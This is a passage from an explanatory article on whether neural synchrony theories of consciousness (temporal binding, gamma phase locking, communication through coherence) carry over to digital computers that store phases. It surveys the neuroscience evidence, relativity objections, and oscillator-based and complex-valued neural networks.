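# Physical simultaneity and stored phase: does synchrony in a digital computer count for theories of consciousness?

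## What do timing-based theories of consciousness say must happen together?

Timing-based theories of consciousness hold that consciousness, or its unity, depends on the coordination of neural events in time. These events are mostly spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal to one another. Coordination here means when spikes in different parts of the brain occur relative to each other, not just how many occur. The idea grew out of a problem about vision and became a theory of consciousness around 1990, and neuroscientists have disagreed about it ever since.

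Timing-based theories of consciousness were written about brains. They are harder to apply to a digital computer, because a program can store numbers that represent the timing of a rhythm, and update them correctly, while nothing in the machine happens at the times those numbers describe. Whether such a machine satisfies a timing-based theory depends on which events must coincide and what function their coincidence serves.

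### Two objects, four units

An oscillation is a quantity that rises and falls over and over. At 40 Hz it completes forty cycles a second, so one cycle takes 25 milliseconds (ms). Its phase is how far it has got through the current cycle, expressed as an angle: 0° at the peak, 180° half a cycle (12.5 ms) later, and 360°, which is 0° again, at the next peak. For a unit *i* that oscillates steadily at frequency *f*, the phase at time *t* is

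θᵢ(t) = 360° × f × t + φᵢ

where φᵢ is the unit's head start. If two units share a frequency, the difference between their phases is φᵢ − φⱼ, which does not change. This is phase locking. The constant difference may be zero, in which case the units peak together and are synchronous in the ordinary sense, but it need not be.

Suppose a person looks at a red square next to a green circle, and four units in her visual system respond, one each to red, square, green and circle. (A unit may be a single neuron or a whole population.) A green square next to a red circle would activate the same four units just as strongly, so a list of the active units doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Timing offers a possible solution. Let all four units oscillate at 40 Hz, with red and square peaking at 0 and 25 ms, and green and circle at 12.5 and 37.5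 ms. Each unit is exactly as active as before, but the timing now shows the pairing, and if the colours swap, the units need only shift their phases. All four units are phase-locked to one another, since even red and green keep a constant phase difference of 180°, but it is the zero difference between red and square that marks them as one object.

The example is simpler than the problem a brain faces. Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, regard pairing colour and shape at a single place as comparatively easy, because the maps in visual cortex already give each feature a location that can serve as its tag. Joining the separated parts of a half-hidden object is harder. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, considered the still broader problem of combining the movement of a friend's face, its hue and the friend's words, which different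 areas of cortex process.

The temporal binding hypothesis, which proposes that the brain solves the binding problem by timing, goes back to von der Malsburg's *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* (1981). He complained that conventional brain theory had no way to express a relation between active cells, such as that they represent parts of the same object. The brain has too few neurons to express such relations with a dedicated "cardinal" cell for every combination of features. In Shadlen and Movshon's reconstruction of his solution, each neuron carries two signals at once. Its firing rate indicates how well the stimulus matches what it responds to, and the synchrony of its spikes with those of other neurons, to within a few milliseconds, marks it as a member of an assembly. In von der Malsburg's own account, correlations between the cells' signals also control synapses, which switch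 rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state.

In 1989 Gray, Singer and their colleagues reported that many cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats fired in clusters about 25 ms apart, a rhythm of roughly 40 Hz. Activity at two sites about 7 mm apart was most strongly correlated when one long bar swept across both receptive fields (the patches of the visual field to which the cells respond), less so when two separate bars moved in the same direction, and least when the bars moved in opposite directions. One would expect this pattern if synchrony marked the parts of a single object. However, Shadlen and Movshon point out that the 1989 paper documented the comparison in only two cases, and that a long bar also excites the cells between the two sites, which could raise the correlation by itself.

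### From binding to consciousness

According to *Binding and Consciousness* (Revonsuo and Newman, 1999), Crick and Koch were the first to tie binding explicitly to a theory of consciousness. They proposed that attention selects a salient place in the visual field. Feedback, perhaps from the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain with connections to most of the cortex), then starts or synchronises oscillations of somewhere between 35 and 75 Hz in the cortical cells that respond to whatever is at that place. The cells fire in step, and the object they jointly represent enters working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds. Crick and Koch called the result working awareness. In the four-unit example, the units for red and square must fire together for the viewer to have working awareness of a red square.

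Crick and Koch proposed that the oscillations join what the cells already represent, without adding new information about the object. In their view, the oscillations matter because spikes that reach a neuron at the same moment affect its cell body more than the same number of spikes scattered in time, and because a 40 Hz rhythm may set off resonances elsewhere. They also found the idea that the rhythm itself switches on working memory attractive, but admitted that it had no experimental support.

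Binding and consciousness are separate topics. Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, observes that some formulations of the binding problem do not mention consciousness. A sorting robot also has to pair red with square, and we need not suppose that it sees anything. So even if the temporal binding hypothesis fully explained binding, linking binding to consciousness would require separate evidence.

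*Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (Engel, Fries and colleagues, including Singer, 1999) proposes that synchrony contributes to consciousness by selecting signals. Millisecond synchrony groups cells and makes the group stand out, because downstream populations respond better to synchronised spikes than to dispersed ones. Signals that stand out gain access to consciousness. The group denied holding a "40-Hz thesis", since they considered synchrony the essential feature and signals without a regular rhythm can also be synchronous. In an example from Middlesex University's teaching page *Synchrony, Another Model*, the cells for one object share an uneven firing pattern, at 0, 30, 50, 80 and 100 ms. A later review by Engel and Singer, *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001), extended the role of millisecond synchrony to arousal and working memory.

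Engel and colleagues drew their main evidence from cats that had had a squint since early in life and perceived through one eye at a time, alternating between the two. *Synchronization of oscillatory responses in visual cortex correlates with perception* (Fries, Roelfsema and colleagues, 1997) reports recordings from the primary visual cortex of such cats while they were awake. Synchrony was associated with the signals that won the competition between the eyes, but the average firing rate was not. Engel and colleagues concluded that synchrony may be one of several necessary conditions for awareness. Shadlen and Movshon objected that the team had not measured the cats' perception and neural activity at the same time, so the match between them was conjecture.

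Engel and colleagues conceded that the cat experiments could not settle whether synchrony plays a causal role. Testing this would require abolishing synchrony while leaving every other relevant feature of the neural activity unchanged, which they thought very unlikely in vertebrates in the near future. The closest evidence they could cite was a study in which drugs blocked synchrony in insects without changing average firing rates, and the insects became worse at telling stimuli apart. That is good evidence that a nervous system can use synchrony, though it is not evidence about experience.

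Varela and Thompson, in *Neural Synchrony and the Unity of Mind*, require coordination on a larger scale. They focus on the whole conscious moment more than on the object, and in that moment perception goes together with memory, emotional tone and the preparation of movement. Widely separated regions of the brain must therefore coordinate their activity, and by synchrony Varela and Thompson mean precise phase locking between those regions. Taken literally, this definition covers more than firing at the same time, because the signals for red and green, a steady half cycle apart, are as well locked as those for red and square.

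Their main evidence is a 1999 experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues using Mooney figures, high-contrast black-and-white pictures that people easily see as faces when upright but usually find meaningless upside down. Scalp electrodes recorded activity in the gamma band, the fast rhythms around 40 Hz. When viewers saw a face, phase synchrony between distant electrodes rose 200 to 260 ms after the picture appeared, fell well below baseline at around 500 ms, and rose again near 700 ms, as they pressed the button. Gamma activity was about equally strong whether or not viewers saw a face, but the phase relations differed. Varela and Thompson interpret the drop in synchrony as an active uncoupling that makes way for the next moment of experience. They, too, acknowledge that the human evidence is only correlational.

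### How the theories stand

Shadlen and Movshon judged the temporal binding hypothesis "untenable". They argued that synchrony could at most signal the result of binding. Before the neurons for red and square can fire in phase, something must already have worked out that the two features belong together, and the hypothesis does not explain how. Crick and Koch had already remarked that deciding which neurons should oscillate together was probably not an easy task. The synchrony must also be detected, but a cell that responds only when red and square coincide is in effect a cell for red squares, which is the cardinal cell that the hypothesis was meant to make unnecessary.

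Spikes can also coincide by chance. Take a neuron with ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second. The probability that a given input spike has three others within the next 5 ms is about 0.014, so a cell that needs four near-coincident spikes to fire will rarely do so by accident. But Shadlen and Movshon estimate that a cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for every spike it emits, and at that rate practically every input spike arrives close in time to others. Synchrony can also distinguish only a few groups at once. If it is precise to 5 ms, a 25 ms cycle has room for five groups. If it is precise to 10 ms, the cycle has room for only two, which the red square and the green circle already fill.

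The objection that synchrony does not compute the grouping weakens the theories of consciousness only slightly, since synchrony could matter for awareness even if another process determines what to synchronise. The objections about readers and chance are more serious, because Crick and Koch and Engel's group all rely on receiving cells that respond specially to coincidence. Measurements are needed to establish how finely such cells can discriminate.

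Pieter Roelfsema, who had worked on the squinting cats, later argued in *Solving the binding problem* (2023) that assemblies form when neurons raise their firing rates, and that they need neither oscillate nor synchronise. The announcement on Medical Xpress (2023) says more bluntly that many scientists still believe the synchronisation theory although "we have known for years that it is incorrect". On this account, grouping matters only once a viewer attends to an object. The neurons for red and square would fire more strongly while she attends to the red square, and green and circle could be grouped later. *Solving the binding problem* (2023) still hypothesises that the neurons for one object enhance their activity simultaneously, but a raised firing rate involves many spikes over a stretch of time and does not require any two of them to match to the millisecond.

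In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of rival theories agree on tests beforehand, published a related test in *Nature*. Supporters of integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person sees an image. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 participants, using three methods, and did not find the sustained synchronisation. Neither Crick and Koch nor Engel's group had made this prediction. Revonsuo's group had earlier found that 40 Hz synchronisation accompanied the moment when viewers fused a random-dot pattern into one figure, but not their continued viewing of it, and Engel and colleagues had welcomed the finding as a sign that synchrony serves selection. A defender can therefore say that synchrony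 lets a content into consciousness and need not keep it there, but something else must then sustain the experience.

Neural synchrony is well established, and in a recent review, *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, Gansel still treats it as common and functionally important. But the claim that synchrony binds features has lost support, which also weakens the main reason for thinking that consciousness requires synchrony.

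### Four readings of "together"

The question of which kind of timing matters hardly comes up in a brain, because nothing there records the phase of the red unit as a number. The phase is the state its cells are in, so "red and square are in phase" and "the red cells and the square cells fire at the same time" describe the same fact. Crick and Koch mentioned computers only to deplore "the pernicious influence of the paradigm of the von Neumann digital computer" on psychology. They were objecting to models of the mind made of boxes with labels such as "files" and "CPU", which doesn't settle whether a machine could have the rhythm they described.

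In a computer, having the same phase and happening at the same time are separate facts. A program can store a phase of 0° for red and square and 180° for green and circle, then advance all four numbers by equal steps, which keeps the pairing correct for as long as it runs. The physical time at which the circuits do this work need not match the simulated time the program assigns to the events it models. The requirement that red and square happen together can therefore be read in at least four ways.

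On the **instant reading**, all the required events must hold together at one physical instant. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, gives this its sharpest form. He treats a conscious moment as a conjunction of ingredients and separates two conditions on a window of time:

- for every ingredient, there is an instant in the window at which it holds;
- there is an instant in the window at which every ingredient holds.

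Co-instantiation, Bennett's term for every ingredient being present at a single instant, is a stronger condition than each ingredient being present at some instant, though the two differ only in the order of their quantifiers. His proof uses three states, *a*, *b* and *c*. One ingredient holds in *a* and *c*, and the other in *b* and *c*. A system that passes from *a* to *b* has had both ingredients, but never at once. Bennett calls the postulate that experience needs co-instantiation StrongSync, and the postulate that it does not WeakSync. He also calls them Chord and Arpeggio, after notes played together and notes played in succession. None of the neuroscientists required anything quite as strict as StrongSync. Crick and Koch, for example, wrote of neurons firing "at about the same time".

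On the **fixed-window reading**, the events must fall within a set physical duration, such as a few milliseconds. If the event for red occurs at time *t*₁ and the event for square at *t*₂, then |*t*₁ − *t*₂| ≤ *w* must hold, where *w* is the same length of physical time for every system, fast or slow. This is the natural reading of Engel and colleagues when they speak of a millisecond time scale. Bennett's Arpeggio also uses a window, but he measures its length in steps of physical change rather than milliseconds.

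But the same authors explain that milliseconds matter because synchronous spikes have more effect on the cells they reach, which points to a different reading. On the **receiver reading**, events count as together if they have a joint effect on what receives them that only coinciding inputs have. The width of the window then depends on the receiver, since the effect of the red spike must not have faded by the time the square spike arrives. If the effect faded ten times more slowly, the window would be roughly ten times wider, so no particular number of milliseconds matters in itself. The switching synapses that von der Malsburg proposed also fit this reading.

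On the **stored-phase reading**, correct relations among the stored phases are enough, whatever the timing of the hardware. Descriptions of synchrony as a tag give this reading some support, as does Crick and Koch's remark that the cells for one object must carry a "common label". If synchrony only marks which units belong together, another mark that the rest of the system uses in the same way might do as well. Varela and Thompson's phase locking is also a relation that one could calculate from stored numbers, but they would hardly accept the calculation as a substitute, because they insist that the processes in question are necessarily embodied in a living organism.

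Suppose a processor updates red, square, green and circle one after another, all within a microsecond, and the stored phases stand in the right relations. If the updates are the events that count, no two of the relevant events happen at the same instant. All four fall within a few milliseconds, so the fixed-window reading groups green and circle with red and square and fails to separate the two objects. On the receiver reading, the answer depends on whether some later operation takes in red and square jointly in a way that it could not take in red and green. It also depends on whether an operation on stored numbers counts as receiving coincident inputs at all.

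## How close to simultaneous are synchronous events in a brain?

Spikes that neuroscientists call synchronous rarely occur at exactly the same time. According to *Time Is of the Essence*, a 2022 review, some criteria for precise synchrony require spikes to be well under 1 ms apart, while others allow up to 20 ms. A spike lasts about a millisecond, so one of two synchronous spikes can end before the other begins.

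### Delays, jitter and summation

Neighbouring neurons influence each other within a few milliseconds, but signals between distant regions can take tens of milliseconds. A worked example in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) uses a speed of 10 metres per second. At that speed, a spike takes 15 ms to travel 0.15 m, which is more than half of a 40 Hz cycle.

Bennett also uses published estimates of how long signals take to cross the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, in 15 primates from 14 species. In four of the animals, a signal takes more than 25 ms to cross along a fibre of median thickness. Thicker fibres are faster, but even at the 95th percentile of thickness, the crossing takes more than 5 ms in ten of the fifteen. These are one-way times, and a signal and its reply take about twice as long. So when areas in opposite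 hemispheres fire within 2 or 3 ms of each other, it is unlikely that the spikes in one have just triggered the spikes in the other, and something else must align them.

Spike times also jitter from one cycle to the next. *Timescales of Multineuronal Activity Patterns Reflect Temporal Structure of Visual Stimuli* counts spikes about 1 to 5 ms apart as near-coincident, which is 14° to 72° of a 40 Hz cycle. The shared phase of 0° for red and square in the earlier four-unit example is therefore best understood as an average.

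A receiving neuron can tolerate some scatter because it adds up its inputs over a stretch of time. This is how it detects coincidences:

1. A spike arrives and lets current into the cell. The fast currents fade with a time constant (the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value) of less than 10 ms.
2. The current raises the cell's voltage, which then leaks away with a time constant τ of between 5 and 30 ms.
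3. If a second spike arrives before the voltage has leaked away, its effect adds to what is left of the first.
4. If the sum reaches a threshold, the cell fires.

Suppose each input spike raises the voltage by an amount *A*, and the second arrives Δ milliseconds after the first. At that moment the voltage is

V = A(1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

If the threshold is 1.5*A*, the cell fires only when Δ is at most τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ. The coincidence window is then 3.5 ms for a cell with τ = 5 ms and 21 ms for one with τ = 30 ms.

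In the four-unit example, red and green peak 12.5 ms apart. Their combined effect on the fast cell is 1.08*A*, so it correctly stays silent. On the slow cell it is 1.66*A*, so the cell fires just as it would for red and square, and doesn't distinguish the two objects. A cell of this kind needs a time constant below about 18 ms to separate them. Real cortical neurons have thousands of inputs rather than two, and *Time Is of the Essence* adds that well-timed inhibition can narrow the window substantially, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how well a real cell performs.

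Experimenters can test for coincidence detection directly. *Increased Signal Delays and Unaltered Synaptic Input Pattern Recognition* describes an experiment on slices of rat cortex. Researchers stimulated two sets of inputs to the same neuron, varied the delay between the two stimulations, and recorded how often the neuron fired.

The width of the window varies a good deal, even between cells that do similar work. *Roles for Coincidence Detection in Coding Amplitude-Modulated Sounds* compares measurements from the lateral superior olive, a part of the brainstem that processes differences between the sounds at the two ears. The average membrane time constant was about 1.1 ms in gerbils and 8.5 ms in rats. With the threshold in the example, the windows would be roughly 0.8 and 6 ms wide. The receiver reading predicts this variation, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed-window reading that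 sets the same number of milliseconds for every system.

Delays separate the two readings further, because a receiver responds to when spikes arrive, not when they are sent. Suppose red's spikes take 5 ms to reach a certain cell and square's take 15 ms. If red and square fire at the same moment, their spikes reach the cell 10 ms apart. For the spikes to arrive together, red must fire 10 ms after square. Those same spikes can still reach another cell well apart. If a second cell, closer to square, had the two delays reversed, red's spikes would reach it 20 ms after square's.

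### Synchrony across a distance

The first studies of gamma rhythms in widely separated brain areas found phase differences near zero. *When Long-Range Zero-Lag Synchronization is Feasible in Cortical Networks* calls this result remarkable because the areas can only influence each other after a delay.

*Self-Organized Near-Zero-Lag Synchronization Induced by Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity in Cortical Populations* outlines one explanation, dynamical relaying, in which two outer areas exchange signals with a third area between them. In the simplest case all the delays are equal, so each burst of spikes from the middle area reaches both outer areas at the same moment and shifts their rhythms in the same way. Their own bursts travel back and adjust the middle area's rhythm. After some cycles the outer areas peak together despite the delays, because a burst that arrives too late for the current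 cycle can still help to time the next one.

Gollo, Mirasso and colleagues (2014) report in *Mechanisms of Zero-Lag Synchronization in Cortical Motifs* that relaying withstands noise and mismatched components better than the other mechanisms modellers have proposed. They also found that a middle area that drives the other two without receiving input from them does not synchronize them reliably, contrary to what many in the field believed.

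Without a relay, the delay strongly affects the phase difference two areas settle into. *Phase-Coherence Transitions and Communication in the Gamma Range between Delay-Coupled Neuronal Populations* reports a model in which two populations excite each other directly. Short delays lock them in phase, and longer ones lock them half a cycle apart. At 40 Hz a cycle lasts 25 ms, so when the populations are half a cycle apart, a burst that takes 12.5 ms to travel from either one arrives at the other's peak. Each population therefore affects the other most strongly, although the two never peak together. In the four-unit example, the same half-cycle difference kept red apart from green. Whether a phase difference joins two units or separates them therefore depends on the delays between them and on whatever reads their signals.

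Communication through coherence makes use of this dependence. Pascal Fries, the first author of the study of squinting cats, proposed that brain areas communicate well when their rhythms have the right phase relation. *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015) states the mechanism. In each gamma cycle a group of neurons becomes excitable, and inhibition follows shortly afterwards. Spikes that arrive before the inhibition activate the group effectively, and later ones have less effect. If a burst takes *d* seconds to travel, the receiving group should therefore lag behind the sender by *d*, which in degrees is

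Δφ = 360° × f × d

For a 40 Hz rhythm and a delay of 6.25 ms, communication works best when the receiver lags the sender by 90°, a quarter of a cycle. Simultaneous peaks would make communication worse, because each burst would arrive a quarter of a cycle after the receiver's peak.

The original hypothesis allowed for such a lag when signals flow one way but assumed zero lag when they flow both ways. *Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays* (2015) revised the hypothesis to include a delay in each direction, after recordings had shown that gamma synchrony between areas comes with a lag. *Enhanced behavioral performance through interareal gamma and beta synchronization* adds that in the visual system, gamma rhythms carry influence mainly from lower areas to higher ones, and the slower beta rhythm mainly in the opposite direction.

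The hypothesis remains contested. Vinck, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *Principles of large-scale neural interactions*, discuss major challenges to it and set out rival mechanisms. In one of these, "coherence-through-communication", coherence results from communication instead of enabling it. If one area passes a rhythmic signal to another, the second area's activity contains a delayed copy of the first's, so the two are phase-locked whether or not the locking serves any purpose. This mechanism also involves a delay, so it doesn't support the idea that synchronous areas must be active at the same instant.

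### What a measure of phase locking leaves out

Many experiments on consciousness and synchrony rely on the phase-locking value (PLV). For two signals with phases φ₁ and φ₂, measured on each of *N* trials, it is

PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(i(φ₁ − φ₂))|

Each term of the sum can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 whose direction is the phase difference on one trial. The formula averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. If the phase difference is random, the arrows point in all directions, mostly cancel, and give a value near 0. If the phase difference is a constant *c* on every trial, every arrow is exp(i*c*), so their average is also exp(i*c*), which has length 1 whatever the value of *c*.

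A pair of signals can therefore be closer to simultaneous than another pair and still have a lower PLV. Two 40 Hz signals that stay a quarter-cycle apart have a PLV of 1, although their peaks are always 6.25 ms apart. If the first signal is instead 45° ahead on half the trials and 45° behind on the rest, the peaks are only about 3.1 ms apart, but the PLV falls to 0.71.

Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) report one of the best-known experiments to use this measure in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*. Fifteen volunteers saw a word for 33 ms between two masks, which were patterns of squares and diamonds, and then judged whether a second word was the same. The team made the first word visible or invisible by changing the brightness of the masks. The volunteers were right 94.5% of the time when the word was visible and 52.2% of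 the time when it was not, about the rate expected from guessing. In a separate test, twenty people responded 15 ms faster to words related to a hidden word, so their brains had processed words they had not seen.

The team recorded from 64 electrodes on the scalp. Between 80 and 130 ms after the word appeared, phase synchrony at 50 to 57 Hz, averaged over all 2,016 pairs of electrodes, was higher for visible words than for invisible ones (p = 0.044). The strength of the gamma oscillations did not differ detectably (p = 0.448). The p-value for synchrony is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the sample of fifteen people is small, but later studies found similar patterns. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from inside the brains of ten patients and found that unseen words produced gamma activity without coherent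 activity over long distances. For touch, *Dynamic large-scale network synchronization from perception to action* reports that gamma synchrony fell below its baseline when people missed a stimulus.

The PLV in the 2007 experiment shows that the timing between distant sites was more consistent from trial to trial when people saw the word, but it can't show that the sites were active at the same time. Melloni and colleagues also estimated each phase from 128 ms of the recording, about seven cycles at these frequencies, so even a single phase value doesn't describe an instant.

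The team's defence of the result depends on the sites not being simultaneous. Electrical activity from a single source spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes at once, which can look like synchrony between areas. This spurious synchrony must have zero lag. The phase differences in the experiment were scattered widely and did not centre on zero, which the team used as evidence that the synchrony was real. Bennett cites the study as tentative support for co-instantiation, but long-range coordination with a spread of lags is a weaker finding than activity at one shared instant.

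### Relativity and the exact instant

The instant reading also runs into a problem from physics. In special relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous. If two events a distance *L* apart happen at the same time for one observer, then for another who moves at speed *v* along the line between them they are separated by

Δt = γvL/c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

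and *c* is the speed of light. For events 0.15 m apart in a brain and an observer at half the speed of light, γ is about 1.15 and the disagreement is about 0.3 nanoseconds. A 5 ms window is some 17 million times longer. For someone who walks past at 1 metre per second, the disagreement shrinks to about two billionths of a nanosecond.

A theory that works in milliseconds can ignore such differences, but one that requires an exact instant has to specify which observer's instant it means. Geoffrey Lee discussed how experience fits into a relativistic world in *Consciousness in a Space-Time World* (2007), and Pruss (2020) states the difficulty compactly in *Relativity, brains and the unity of consciousness*. Suppose a person hears a sound and feels a pinch at the same moment, and different parts of the brain underlie the two experiences. The neural event for the sound comes first for some observers,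 and the one for the pinch comes first for others. But surely what the person experiences does not depend on the observer. Pruss concludes that if the order of experiences is the same for all observers, physical states alone cannot determine the precise stream of consciousness.

Pruss reports a student's observation that a brain has no single exact frame of reference, since its parts move slightly differently whenever the head wobbles. This is a problem for the reply that the brain's own frame is the one that counts. A reader of Pruss's blog (2017) had earlier pointed out that light crosses the brain in about a nanosecond, whereas experience changes over about a tenth of a second. This difference is a good reason to doubt both that relativity affects anyone's experience and that experience requires an exact instant.

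A better defence of the instant reading is that its ingredients need not be instantaneous. Lee has since stressed that the physical correlates of experience take time, because a neuron cannot fire in an instant. If all the ingredients are present together for more than about 0.5 nanoseconds, the time light takes to cross the 0.15 m between them, every observer will find some instant at which they are all present. Observers will disagree only about which moments in one part of the brain are simultaneous with which moments in another. Bennett's condition requires only that such an instant exists, so it survives the objection if the ingredients are present together for that long.

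### Which readings remain

The instant reading also faces a problem about how long the ingredients last. If the ingredients are single spikes, a jitter of a few milliseconds will often keep them from overlapping, so that even red and square are not co-instantiated. If they are the voltage changes that spikes leave behind, they may last 20 ms. Red's would then overlap with green's for 15 ms of every 25 ms cycle, and all four ingredients would at times be present together. Co-instantiation would hold, but it would no longer separate the two objects. A defender would have to find ingredients that last long enough to overlap within an object but not between objects, and nothing in the recordings identifies such ingredients. The neuroscience gives little reason to adopt the instant reading, though it does not refute it.

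The fixed-window reading could still hold if the window roughly describes one kind of brain. It is harder to defend as a universal rule, because the windows of real cells depend on their membranes and inputs. The receiver reading explains why the windows differ and why a constant lag can be better than no lag. It is also compatible with relativity. Events at the same time and place are simultaneous for every observer, as Nautilus explains, and spikes that converge on one small patch of a cell nearly meet that condition.

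The stored-phase reading also remains open, mainly because these experiments did not test it. The PLV is a relation among numbers, which Melloni's team calculated from a recording. Anyone with the file could compute the same value today, long after the volunteers' experience ended. Few people would say that the file is aware of a word, so a defender of the reading needs to explain what a running program does with its stored phases that a file does not. In the volunteers' brains, the phases were always physical events with physical effects. Only experiments that shift or slow neural timing could begin to show whether the phase relations or the physical events mattered.

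## How does a digital computer store a phase?

A digital computer stores a phase the way it stores any other number, as a pattern of bits. The red unit's phase of 0° might be a row of thirty-two zeros, and the green unit's 180° another fixed pattern. Neither pattern oscillates, and the circuits hold each one steady until the program changes it. Any rhythm is in how the program changes these numbers. Some programs follow simulated time closely and never store a phase, while others store phases and have no simulated time.

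### Spikes assigned to time steps

A spiking simulation imitates neurons in small steps of simulated time. Take the leaky cell from the previous section, which fires when its voltage reaches 1.5*A*, and give it a time constant of 10 ms and a time step of 0.1 ms. In every step the program does three things:

1. It multiplies the stored voltage by e^(−0.1/10), or about 0.99, to imitate the leak.
2. It adds *A* for each input spike assigned to that step.
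3. If the total has reached 1.5*A*, it records an output spike under the number of the step and resets the voltage.

If red and square both spike in step 0, the voltage reaches 2*A* and the simulated cell fires. Green spikes in step 125, 12.5 ms later in simulated time. If the inputs are red and green, only 0.29*A* of red's contribution is left when green spikes, so the total is 1.29*A* and the cell stays silent.

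The simulated cell therefore detects coincidence just as the equation for the real cell predicts. But two simulated spikes coincide because they have the same step number, and the processor could take a microsecond or a minute between computing one and computing the other. The program never stores a phase, although we can calculate one from the step number. At 40 Hz a cycle lasts 250 steps, so a spike at step 125 of the cycle has a phase of 180°.

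Reichert and Serre (2013), in *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks*, started from a simulation of this kind. They fed a detailed model neuron two rhythmic spike trains of the same frequency and varied the phase difference between them. The neuron's firing rate, averaged over 15-second runs, depended on that difference. They then looked for simpler arithmetic that would have the same effect without spikes.

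### Angles that pull on each other

A phase-oscillator network leaves out the spikes and stores one angle per unit. Most such networks use a version of a rule that Yoshiki Kuramoto devised to describe how coupled oscillators, such as chemical and biological ones, fall into step. For *N* units it is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + dt[ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)]

The arrow means the program replaces the old phase with the new one. The unit's natural frequency, ωᵢ, is the speed at which it would cycle on its own. The length of the time step is dt, and *K* is the coupling strength. The sine is positive when the other unit is ahead by less than half a cycle, so a unit that lags speeds up and a unit that leads slows down.

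Take two units with a natural frequency of zero and phases of 0 and 1.5708 radians (90°), and let *K* = 2 and dt = 0.1. *K*/*N* is then 1, and one step goes as follows:

- first unit: 0 + 0.1 × sin(1.5708 − 0) = 0.1
- second unit: 1.5708 + 0.1 × sin(0 − 1.5708) = 1.4708

Both lines use the old phases, even if the processor computes one line after the other. The difference shrinks from 90° to about 78.5° in this step and to 67.3° in the next, and it continues towards zero. If the natural frequencies differ, the units can still lock, but with a lag. With the same *K* and natural frequencies 1 radian per unit of time apart, the faster unit settles 30° ahead.

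In the worked step, neither unit completes a cycle. Both phases drift towards 45° and stop there. If both units had the same natural frequency above zero, the program would add the same amount to each phase at every step, and the difference between them would still pass through 90°, 78.5° and 67.3°. The stored phases therefore have the same relation whether or not anything oscillates, even in simulated time. Engel and colleagues did not think synchrony required a regular rhythm, but they did assume that there were spikes to synchronise. A defender of the stored-phase reading has to decide whether two numbers that drift together and stop are enough to count as synchrony.

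*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known current network of this type. Each unit is an arrow of length 1 that can point in several dimensions, which generalises the single angle. Every pair of units has its own coupling strength instead of sharing one *K*. Pairs with a positive coupling tend to align, and pairs with a negative coupling tend to point in opposite directions. In the four-unit example, positive couplings within each object and negative ones between objects would bring red and square together and push green and circle half a cycle away from them.

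Anyone who chose those couplings would already have solved the binding problem. Shadlen and Movshon made this objection to synchrony in the brain. In this network the couplings come from training. Some versions learn fixed values, while others learn to recompute the couplings from the current state of the units using attention, a standard technique for calculating how strongly each part of an input should affect every other part. Much of the knowledge of what belongs together is therefore in the learned weights, and the synchronisation applies it to a particular image.

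The network also learns the length of its time step, so a step doesn't correspond to any number of milliseconds. After the last step, the next layer receives the lengths of weighted sums of the arrows. These lengths stay the same if all the arrows turn together, so only the arrows' directions relative to each other matter.

Miyato and colleagues tested how well the resulting groups matched the objects in computer-generated scenes with textured surfaces, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Their network scored 88.5, and the best method that reserves a separate slot for each object scored 92.9. They also trained it on Sudoku and then gave it harder puzzles with fewer digits filled in. Running it for more steps than in training raised the share it solved from 17% to 52%, while a comparable network without oscillators improved from 14% to 34%. The published figure of 89.5%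 also relies on selecting among 4,096 attempts at each puzzle, based on how well the units had settled, but the phase updates appear to help even without this selection.

Unlike neurons, these units are never silent, because every arrow has length 1. The red unit would have a phase even with nothing red in view. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, propose using ordinary units to represent how strongly a neuron fires and oscillating units to handle the exchange of information.

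Some recent networks have dropped the oscillation. In *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback*, Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues (2026) left out the natural frequencies for simplicity, so their units align without rotating on their own. They added a force that pushed apart cells for which the network predicted different digits, and this version solved about 91.5% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. In one puzzle they examined closely, almost all the blank cells pointed the same way before the puzzle was solved, which meant that the network had not yet distinguished the digits. Once it was solved, cells with the same digit were aligned and cells with different digits had moved apart.

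### Phase as the angle of an activation

In an ordinary artificial neural network, a unit's output, or activation, is a single number. The next unit multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds the results. In a complex-valued network, the activation is a complex number, *z* = *r*e^(iφ), which one can picture as an arrow of length *r* pointing at the angle φ. Reichert and Serre interpret the length as a firing rate and the angle as the time of greatest activity.

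When two arrows are added, the length of the sum depends on the difference between their phases. Two arrows of length 1 have a sum of length 2 if they point the same way, about 1.41 if they are a quarter-cycle apart, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. This arithmetic reproduces the effect of signals arriving together at a receiving cell, but it involves no leaking voltage and no interval between arrivals.

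Reichert and Serre considered the zero unrealistic, because strong excitatory input should drive a neuron to some extent even when it is badly timed. They therefore averaged the length of the sum with the sum of the lengths:

input = ½|z₁ + z₂| + ½(|z₁| + |z₂|)

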